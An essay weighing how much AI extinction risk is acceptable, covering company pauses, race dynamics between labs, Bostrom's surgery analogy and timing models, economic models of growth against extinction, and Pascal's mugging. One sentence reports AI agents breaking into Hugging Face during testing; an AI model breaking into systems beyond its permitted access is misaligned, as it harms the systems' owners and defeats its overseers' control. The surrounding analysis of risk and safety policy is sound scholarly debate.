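Evan Hubinger knows that companies release models in stages, so his estimate of more than 10% presumably already includes the chance that they will see trouble coming and stop. Reducing the estimate for that reason would be a mistake. Suppose the risk would be 50% without any warnings, and developers have an 80% chance of noticing the danger in time and stopping. The risk is then 10%, and cutting it by another 80%, to 2%, would count the same protection twice.

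Developers also need to recognise the last safe moment to stop. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), superintelligence may develop slowly enough for societies to adapt, or AI may speed up AI research so much that each generation quickly produces a better one. Sceptics of the faster path point out that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement and production. But a company could use a new model for research before releasing it, so the dangerous step might happen between two releases, unseen by anyone outside the company.

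Amodei thinks that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He also estimates that Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by six weeks will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Companies can pause between models, but their pauses so far have been so short that the comparison with boarding a plane is not much harsher than it should be.

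### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks we can draw a lesson from older technologies even if AI doesn't closely resemble them. In the paper that uses the Challenger case, he states a general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and suggested "big bang, low bar". The bar is how likely a disaster must be before we take it seriously.

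Price gives no formula, but an example shows why a smaller chance of disaster can justify a precaution when more lives are at stake. Suppose that an extra safety check costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a disaster, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. If the disaster would kill seven people, as the Challenger disaster did, the check is worth its cost when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 14. That threshold falls to 1 in 16 billion if the disaster would kill eight billion people.

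Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observed that institutions set their standards of proof according to which mistake would be worse. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that setting aside a warning of extinction requires much stronger evidence than investigating it. He was criticising a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, in which the editors told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI was already causing harm. He replied that society could deal with both problems, and that the editors had no expertise that could justify dismissing the warning.

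Price grants several differences between AI and Challenger. Boisjoly and his colleagues were obviously the right experts, since they had designed the part they were worried about, and the launch was the next morning. AI that matches human abilities was not "launching tomorrow", and the experts disagreed about it. NASA also had procedures for weighing engineers' advice, though they failed, while in 2023 no institution had that job for AI. He thinks journals and scientific academies have to take on more of the responsibility until one does. Finally, Challenger carried seven people, far fewer than an AI catastrophe could kill. The first difference makes the comparison too harsh on AI, and the other two make it too mild.

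He also responds to the objection that the engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers don't. He says there were no large trials of O-rings in freezing weather either, so the difference is one of degree. This is right about the night before the launch, but the engineers had measured damage from earlier flights, and statisticians could later calculate a risk from those measurements. Nobody has comparable measurements for extinction.

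Price uses commercial aviation as a rough standard. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 12 million flights, which he rounds to one in 10 million. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. It's unclear what should count as a flight in AI development. If companies release 100 leading models in a decade and Hubinger's 10% risk is spread evenly over them, each release carries a risk of about 1 in 950, roughly 10,000 times Price's limit.

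One objection is that the rule would forbid almost everything, because someone can always imagine a disaster big enough to outweigh its improbability. Price imagines a critic asking, as the NASA official asked Thiokol, "When do you want us to launch – never?" He accepts that the objection is reasonable, but replies that decision makers should rely on experts to separate credible warnings from invented ones. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the stated probabilities of catastrophe are far from tiny.

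That is a good answer to someone who accepts the experts' estimates, but someone who thinks the real figure is one in a billion can still raise the objection. The rule also makes a stronger case for investigating a risk than for forbidding a technology, because a very small chance of extinction can easily justify a £1 million check, while a long halt to AI would cost vastly more.

### The race between companies

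Unlike a passenger who stays behind, an AI company that stops may leave the work to a more reckless competitor. Suppose a careful company would create a 10% risk of catastrophe by building superintelligence, and its rivals would create a 15% risk. Assume also that only the first system matters, because whoever builds it can prevent the others from doing harm.

| Risk of catastrophe | Rivals would build | Rivals would hold back |
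|---|---|---|
| Careful company builds first | 10% | 10% |
| Careful company holds back | 15% | 0% |

If the rivals would go ahead with probability 0.8, holding back leaves a risk of 0.8 × 15% = 12%. The careful company can therefore say that it makes the world safer by creating a 10% risk. Its rivals may say the same about themselves, yet if they all held back, none of them would create any risk.

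People in the industry do reason this way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories said that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Elon Musk, less troubled, said he had joined the race because "you can either be a spectator or a participant".

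The situation in the table is more hopeful than a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. If the rivals hold back, the careful company lowers the risk by holding back too, so companies that cared only about safety would all stop once they could trust each other. Profit makes this harder, because a company might want to build even if its rivals had stopped. Bove reported that Stuart Russell believes every chief executive of a leading AI company wants to disarm, but that any who did so alone would lose ground to competitors and be fired by investors.

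Racing can also raise the risks in the table. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team that cuts safety is more likely to win, so its rivals cut theirs too, even though a disaster would leave every team with nothing. More teams can make this worse. *To regulate or not* (2019) found that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. If each team has a 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 19% with two teams and 41% with five.

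In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 people, who played in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, for more money. Unsafe moves raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. They were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

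The researchers looked for these last two patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the evidence is preliminary. In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. The results still suggest that cautious people may behave recklessly in a race, which would make a company's good intentions less reassuring.

### Replies to the race argument

The careful company's 10% depends on its system preventing the rivals from doing harm. If it builds superintelligence and the rivals still have a 0.8 probability of building theirs, the total risk is

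1 − (0.9 × 0.88) = 20.8%,

where 0.88 is the chance of surviving the rivals. That is much worse than the 12% from holding back. Amodei hopes that Anthropic will instead lead a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. In this example, its influence would have to cut the rivals' risk from 15% to below 2.8% just to make up for the danger it added.

A company may also misjudge its own risk. If the true risk is 13% instead of 10%, holding back is better even under the original assumptions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that motivated reasoning had once kept him from seeing that his work could do harm. He rejects each company's claim that it must win because only it would use AI morally, and says that none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

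Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks people should act in ways that would still work if everyone acted that way. If two companies each believe that their own risk is 10% and the other's is 15%, both will build, and at least one of them is mistaken.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies must stop even if others continue. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to be ahead, so that they can stop just short of superintelligence, use their lead for safety research, and release a safer system just before the others catch up. They couldn't do this if they had already stopped and lost their lead. Mowshowitz (2026), replying in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*,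 agrees that a global pause will probably fail and that people should prepare for this. But he expects reasonable forms of stopping and warning the public to help even without a global pause.

Alexander compares a company that stops alone to a country that surrenders in a war it tried to avoid, or gives up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) instead compares a careful company that keeps building to a militia that plans to overthrow a government before drug cartels can, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace thinks the government should arrest the militia too. His comparison fits better when the careful company is nearly as dangerous as its rivals, for example when its risk is 10% and theirs is 15%. Alexander's would fit better if the careful company's risk were 0.1%.

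The 0.8 probability that rivals go ahead is not fixed either. The careful company should build only if that probability is above two-thirds (10% ÷ 15%). If its decision to stop influenced governments or competitors enough to lower the probability to 0.6, the remaining risk would be 9%. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) therefore proposes that a company stop first and resume training if nobody follows. The company would lose some of its lead, which is a serious drawback when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Irving also admits that companies would have to judge whether a pause was working from ambiguous evidence, which they don't usually act on.

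The same reasoning applies to countries. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that it could be provoked to start if the United States races. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause first to show that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China insists on racing.

None of this helps a company defend building AI when everyone could stop together. The race argument gives one company a reason to continue, but it also gives governments a reason to impose binding rules on all of them. In September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei's call to slow down, but the White House pushed back, as Goertzel (2026) describes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. Amodei wants a slower pace but opposes a halt. He says authoritarian states must not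 build powerful AI first, which a binding agreement could in principle prevent. But he also says AI will bring great benefits and companies can build it safely, so even a treaty that ended the race might not persuade him to stop.

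## When can a large benefit justify a chance of losing everything?

Few people would go on holiday in a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but many would board it to escape a city where they expected to die. The plane comparison leaves out what passengers would gain by flying. Amodei and other developers expect AI to bring enormous gains, so a fair comparison has to weigh those gains against the risk.

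### The basic rule

Suppose that a person's present prospects are worth V. If they take a gamble and it succeeds, they gain a further G. If it fails, they lose everything and end up with zero. When the probability of failure is p, the expected value of the gamble is (1 − p)(V + G). Taking it is better than declining if this is more than V, which means that

p < G/(V + G).

Suppose a passenger can expect to live another 40 years, or 14,610 days, and values a holiday as much as two extra days of life. The highest acceptable risk of death is then 2/14,612, or about 1 in 7,300. A 10% risk is about 730 times that, and would make sense only if the holiday were worth at least 4.4 extra years of life.

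A patient with severe heart disease, on the other hand, might expect to live six more months without an operation and ten years if it succeeds. V is half a year and G is 9.5 years, so the limit is 95%. People who argue about whether AI is more like a plane or surgery mainly disagree about how large G is compared with V.

The rule assumes that people should maximise expected utility. Some decision theorists prefer rules that give more weight to the worst outcomes, which would lower the limits.

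### Bostrom's case for surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, since about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

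Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means he counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal evaluation would also count people who may be born later. He leaves that evaluation for future work, although it was the basis of his best-known earlier papers on extinction.

People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Remaining life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once would therefore give people a longer average life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If AI raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

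| Gamble | If declined | If it succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight for a holiday | 40 years | 40 years and 2 days | 1 in 7,300 |
| Heart operation | 6 months | 10 years | 95% |
| AI with modest medical benefits | 40 years | 60 years | 33% |
| AI that cures ageing | 40 years | 1,400 years | 97% |

The 97% comes from treating the 1,390th year of life as being as valuable as the next one. Bostrom also considers two reasons why people might not value them equally. Some people care less about benefits the further away they are, which economists represent by discounting, for example by 3% for each year of delay. At that rate, a life with a constant yearly chance of death m is worth 1/(m + 0.03) discounted years. Forty years become 18.2 and 1,400 years become 32.6, so the limit falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. Even immortality would be worth only 33 discounted years, so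 no extension of life could justify a risk above 45%.

Extra years may also matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Drawing on studies of how people value length of life, he takes the value of a life to be its length raised to the power 0.74. He also considers the possibility that life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer. Applying his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching gives these limits:

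| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Longer life only | 97% |
| Diminishing returns | 93% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% |
| Discounting, with life twice as good | 72% |
| Discounting, diminishing returns, and life twice as good | 61% |

All of these are far above Hubinger's 10%. But diminishing returns may be stronger than Bostrom assumes. Without discounting, a person who valued life as he assumes would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to go from 40 remaining years to 80. Most people would probably refuse that too.

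### Waiting for a safer operation

In Bostrom's second model, launching superintelligence is like having an operation that a patient can put off until surgeons have a safer method, at the risk of dying in the meantime. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch, while safety research steadily reduces the risk of catastrophe.

If launching today carries a 10% risk, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point. But it also exposes everyone to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, so it is better to launch at once. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five points and is worthwhile. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

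(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r),

where m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly chance of death before the launch, m<sub>1</sub> is the chance afterwards, and r is the rate at which the risk of catastrophe declines. When research removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and the best moment comes at a risk of 19%.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
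|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | launch now | launch now | wait 1.6 years | wait 1.0 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 1.7 years |
| 80% | wait 14.3 years | wait 13.8 years | wait 4.6 years | wait 1.9 years |
| Risk at which waiting should stop | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

A fairly early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast, because waiting achieves little in the first case and the work is soon finished in the second. Discounting usually lengthens the wait. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years.

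However, the model overstates the chance of dying during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be 200 million out of eight billion, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The average person has 40 years left because most deaths will come decades from now, but the model spreads them evenly from the start. At the real death rate, waiting a year carries a 0.8% chance of dying and, in the example with a 10% risk, still lowers that risk by one percentage point. The best choice is then to wait a few years instead of launching immediately.

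Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it widely, because they can then study the actual system and use it to help with the research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan would fail if the system were already dangerous during testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face.

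A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on superintelligence would make waiting for superintelligence less harmful. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive today could expect to survive until then.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Under the formula, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is best for someone expected to live five more years, and a wait of about 13 years is best for someone expected to live 60 more. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. But in the model they receive the same share of the benefits as everyone else. If only 5% of people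 received the treatment that let them live 1,400 years, average life expectancy would still rise to 108 years and the limit would still be 63%, but the other 95% would risk their lives for no benefit.

### Risks that no payment can justify

Many people expect AI to make them richer, which is a different kind of benefit from a longer life. In 1980 Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, asked how much money would persuade someone to swallow a pill with a given chance of killing them painlessly. He showed that above a certain probability of death, no payment is enough, because money is useless to the dead and each extra dollar is worth less to a survivor who is already rich.

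For example, suppose a person's well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is their yearly consumption as a multiple of its current level, and death counts as zero. Their well-being is now 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. They can therefore gain at most 1, so the limit under the basic rule is 1/(6 + 1), or about 14%.

| Chance of death | Lifelong consumption needed to compensate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times the present level |
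| 5% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 3 times |
| 14% | 43 times |
| 15% | no amount is enough |

For small risks, the payment people would accept is nearly proportional to the probability of death. Howard (2009), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, therefore proposes measuring these risks in micromorts, where one micromort is a one in a million chance of death. Someone who would accept $10 for one micromort should want about $20 for two. This proportion doesn't extend to large risks, so the same person may refuse both $1 million for 100,000 micromorts, which is a 10% chance of death, and $10 million for certain death. Regulators who value a life at $10 million are likewise adding up small risks spread over many people, not estimating what someone would accept to die.

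Howard's result concerns one person's choice about money, so it doesn't rule out a high risk when the reward is extra life, as in surgery. *On fates comparable to death* (Howard, 1984) extended his models from death to lifelong extreme disability. If an AI catastrophe could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, the value of failure would be below zero and every limit based on the simple rule would be too high. For example, if failure were as bad as the remaining 40 years of life are good, the 33% limit for AI with modest medical benefits would fall to 20%.

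### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones uses the same idea to study how much extinction risk society should accept for economic growth. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their yearly consumption of about $40,000. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. People should use the AI for a while, but as they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop when it reaches ten times their consumption, because the 1% risk is then as bad as losing 10% of consumption, which equals the gain.

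How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure it by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3. Writing c again for consumption as a multiple of today's level, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

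6 + ln c if γ = 1, and 7c − 1 if γ = 2.

If γ is 1, this value reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a total risk of 33%. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the AI carried a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, they should never start, because the expected loss would be worth 12% of consumption and the gain only 10%.

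In Jones's second model, society decides whether to take a one-time risk of immediate extinction. He considers three possible rewards: growth of 10% a year, infinite wealth at once, and infinite wealth plus an increase in life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
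| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk because, as Howard found, well-being has an upper bound. If γ is 2, well-being is again 7 − 1/c, and unlimited wealth can raise it only from 6 to 7. That alone would limit the acceptable risk of extinction to 1/7. Jones's limit is half of this because ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring about half of the possible gain even without AI. When γ is 1 or less, well-being has no upper bound, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

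Longer life makes such a difference because it directly offsets the risk of death. At a γ of 2 or 3, a doubled lifespan justifies a 10% risk of extinction, but even infinite wealth does not. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate and still wants to build superintelligence therefore needs to argue that it would greatly extend people's lives, because rapid economic growth alone wouldn't justify the risk.

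In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much lower limits. They compare AI-driven growth of 30% a year with ordinary growth of 1.75%, and discount the future at 3%. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% if γ is 1, but about 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and 1 in 87,000 if γ is 2. They conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

The two lowest limits depend heavily on how present wealth is measured. They imply that people already consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, which leaves almost nothing for AI to improve. If γ is 2, a year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value of six in the same formula raises the limit to about 8%, which is close to his own limit. The evidence that wealth alone can't justify a 10% risk is therefore much stronger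 than the evidence that it can't justify a 0.1% risk.

Their calculations also imply that, if γ is 1.5, society should accept AI that is certain to cause human extinction, provided that this happens at least 196 years after AI takes over. This is because they discount the future at a rate of 3%, so everything after that date makes up only about 0.28% of the total weight. Many people would take this as a reason not to discount future lives in this way.

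Reducing a risk may be worth a great deal even when the risk is worth accepting. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will go ahead with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. In his main example, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Counting one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of output.

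Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

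### What the life-expectancy calculation leaves out

Critics of Bostrom's paper object that people want more than years of healthy life. People may also want their children to outlive them, their culture to continue, or the world to remain one they understand. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, and expects most would find the question absurd.

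Bostrom thinks concern for family and friends largely cancels out, since old people may want to delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry it for their grandparents. This works for relatives who are already alive, but no opposing concern similarly offsets a wish for humanity to continue. People can have that wish without holding an unusual moral theory, just as they care about their own health, so a calculation based only on lifespan and quality of life leaves out part of what existing people want.

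Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results. Suppose that launching now carries a 50% risk, and that this risk falls by 5% a year. By Bostrom's formula, it is then best to wait nine years and launch at a risk of 32%, which gives an average life expectancy of about 770 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy to protect future generations, they could wait 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

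Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader proposed a trade in which a ruler kills 97% of people and the survivors each live 1,400 years. If the ruler chooses the victims by lot, everyone has the same chance of death and the same life expectancy as in a gamble with a 97% risk of extinction, so Bostrom's first model treats the two choices as equally good. Most people would find the trade monstrous, but it would leave 240 million people alive to rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future therefore has a reason to think the gamble is worse.

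Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It ignores fairness and diminishing returns, though his later models include some of these considerations. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would also produce extremely unequal outcomes, with a few people living for centuries and the rest dead.

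The reply about the purpose of the model is fair, but the critic pointed out that the more elaborate models still often recommend launching at a high risk, such as the 32% in the example above. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is weaker when a company deliberately builds a machine it believes may kill everyone. Inequality is a better reason to reject the lottery, though it leads to the odd conclusion that killing the remaining 3% would remove one of the trade's faults. Jones makes the same simplification when he treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower his limits.

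Häggström calls Bostrom's recommendations reckless. He thinks the restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can present rapid development as attractive and, if anyone objects, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström wants him to take responsibility for publishing this calculation first and postponing the one that includes future people. He is afraid that policymakers might use the first calculation, and he also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

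Bostrom has said that he regards the person-affecting view as only one element of a more complicated ethical view, and that philosophers can usefully study such elements separately. He also noted that the patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, so analysing the risks doesn't settle who should decide about AI. His paper's subtitle includes "Existing People", and he writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström's charge of concealment is therefore too strong. But Bostrom also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that he is considering only existing people, and a reader who remembers only that sentence will draw a much more general conclusion than his models support.

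### When future generations count

On the impersonal view, V also includes the lives of future people. Kent's figure of 10<sup>17</sup> future people, each living 100 years, gives a total of 10<sup>19</sup> years of life. If superintelligence gave 1,360 extra years to each of the eight billion people alive today but did nothing for anyone born later, the gain would be about 10<sup>13</sup> years. The basic rule then gives a limit of about one in a million, compared with 97% when only existing people count.

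But this assumes that future people gain nothing from AI. If they benefit too, G grows along with V and the limit can be high again. Jones gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles everyone's lifespan, including that of people not yet born. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being should then accept up to a 50% risk of extinction, however many generations there are. But if AI brings only wealth, his limit falls towards zero as people give more weight to the future.

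The 50% limit applies when the choice is between taking the risk now and never having the benefit. If people can get the same benefit later at a lower risk, future generations lose very little by waiting. Delaying superintelligence by a century would give up 100 of the billion years that Kent assumed, or one part in 10 million, so on those figures the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 10 million. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view.

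Waiting has another drawback, because humanity might destroy itself in the meantime through a nuclear war or an engineered disease that superintelligence could have prevented. Suppose these other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and safe superintelligence would remove them. If the risk from AI is now 10% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who gives overwhelming weight to future generations should wait about 22 years, until it has fallen to about 1%. After that, each further year would add more risk from the other dangers than it removed from AI. Under the same assumptions about AI, the best choice in Bostrom's timing model for existing people is to launch immediately.

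## Can a tiny chance of an enormous loss settle a decision?

When a calculation includes every future generation, even a very small chance of extinction can outweigh large and certain harms to people alive now. If only the eight billion people alive today count, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected loss of eight lives. If Kent's 10<sup>17</sup> future people count too, the expected loss is 100 million lives, and someone who maximises expected value should let 50 million people die to remove the risk.

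Estimates of the future population can go much higher. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes a 2013 paper in which Nick Bostrom estimates that a spacefaring civilisation could support at least 10<sup>52</sup> human lives in digital form. Bostrom gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being right. He still concluded that lowering existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His figures actually imply ten billion times more than that.)

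Unlikely outcomes dominate an expected-loss calculation whenever the size of the loss grows faster than its probability shrinks. Suppose each possible disaster is a hundred times larger than the last but only ten times rarer. Each then adds ten times as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the decision depends mainly on disasters that will almost certainly never happen. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that any chance of a gain or loss, however tiny, can outweigh any certain ordinary outcome if the gain or loss is large enough.

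### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to persuade the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. He offers to come back the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance that he is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal replies that the mugger is much less likely to keep the larger promise. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. When asked, Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would use them to keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion.

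The mugger then makes his final offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal expects to gain 100 days by giving up one, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal's first answer was a better defence. If a promise ten times larger is at least ten times less likely to come true, the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. Pascal lost this defence when he accepted a single probability for promises of every size. But probabilities don't always fall that fast. For example, a bomb that could kill ten times as many people isn't necessarily ten times less likely to work.

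Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal’s Mugging*, had already named the problem, using a threat instead of a promise. A stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, gave a version without supernatural powers. A stranger in a pub wants a free pint, and his argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it.

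One reply is that Pascal has a similarly tiny chance of gaining by refusing, since some other magician might reward him for keeping his wallet. This works only if the two chances match very closely. If the chance of that reward is 1% smaller than the chance that the mugger delivers, the mugger's offer is still worth one day on balance, as much as the wallet, and he can always promise more. Huw Price advises letting experts separate credible warnings from invented ones. That deals with the mugger, but not with a tiny risk that the experts consider real.

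### A chain of good trades

It is difficult to avoid being a fanatic. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, which seems an excellent trade. He then keeps offering new tickets, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999.

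| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | 1 in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected value accepts all 50,000 and almost certainly dies that night.

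Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. A reckless person takes every trade, giving up a sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. This is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid person refuses at some point, and must then say that no increase in the prize could make up for a 0.1% fall in its probability. The third option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who takes this option and thinks the first ticket is better than the last can end up paying a little for each exchange and finishing with the ticket they started with.

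Timidity looks sensible for the last few thousand trades but much less so in another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to modify it so that when it works, it will usually save 10,000 lives, but in 1% of those cases will save only 999. That is clearly an improvement. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives and saves nobody in the bad cases. A person who is timid about this slight fall in probability has to reject at least one of the modifications, although each saves only one fewer life in an unlikely case and ten times as many in a much more likely one.

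The same chain works for losses, starting with one certain death, then a 99.9% chance of ten deaths, and so on. If each prospect is worse than the last, one certain death is better than a tiny chance of enough deaths. But this chain only works if losses can grow without limit. Suppose extinction means the loss of 10<sup>17</sup> lives and no loss can be larger. A chain from one certain death to a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then has about 20,700 steps, and each step raises the number of deaths by only about 0.2%. It isn't obvious that a loss 0.2% larger is worse when it is also 0.1% less likely. Someone who maximises expected value would call it worse, but people who doubt that rule give up much less by rejecting this chain than by rejecting the devil's.

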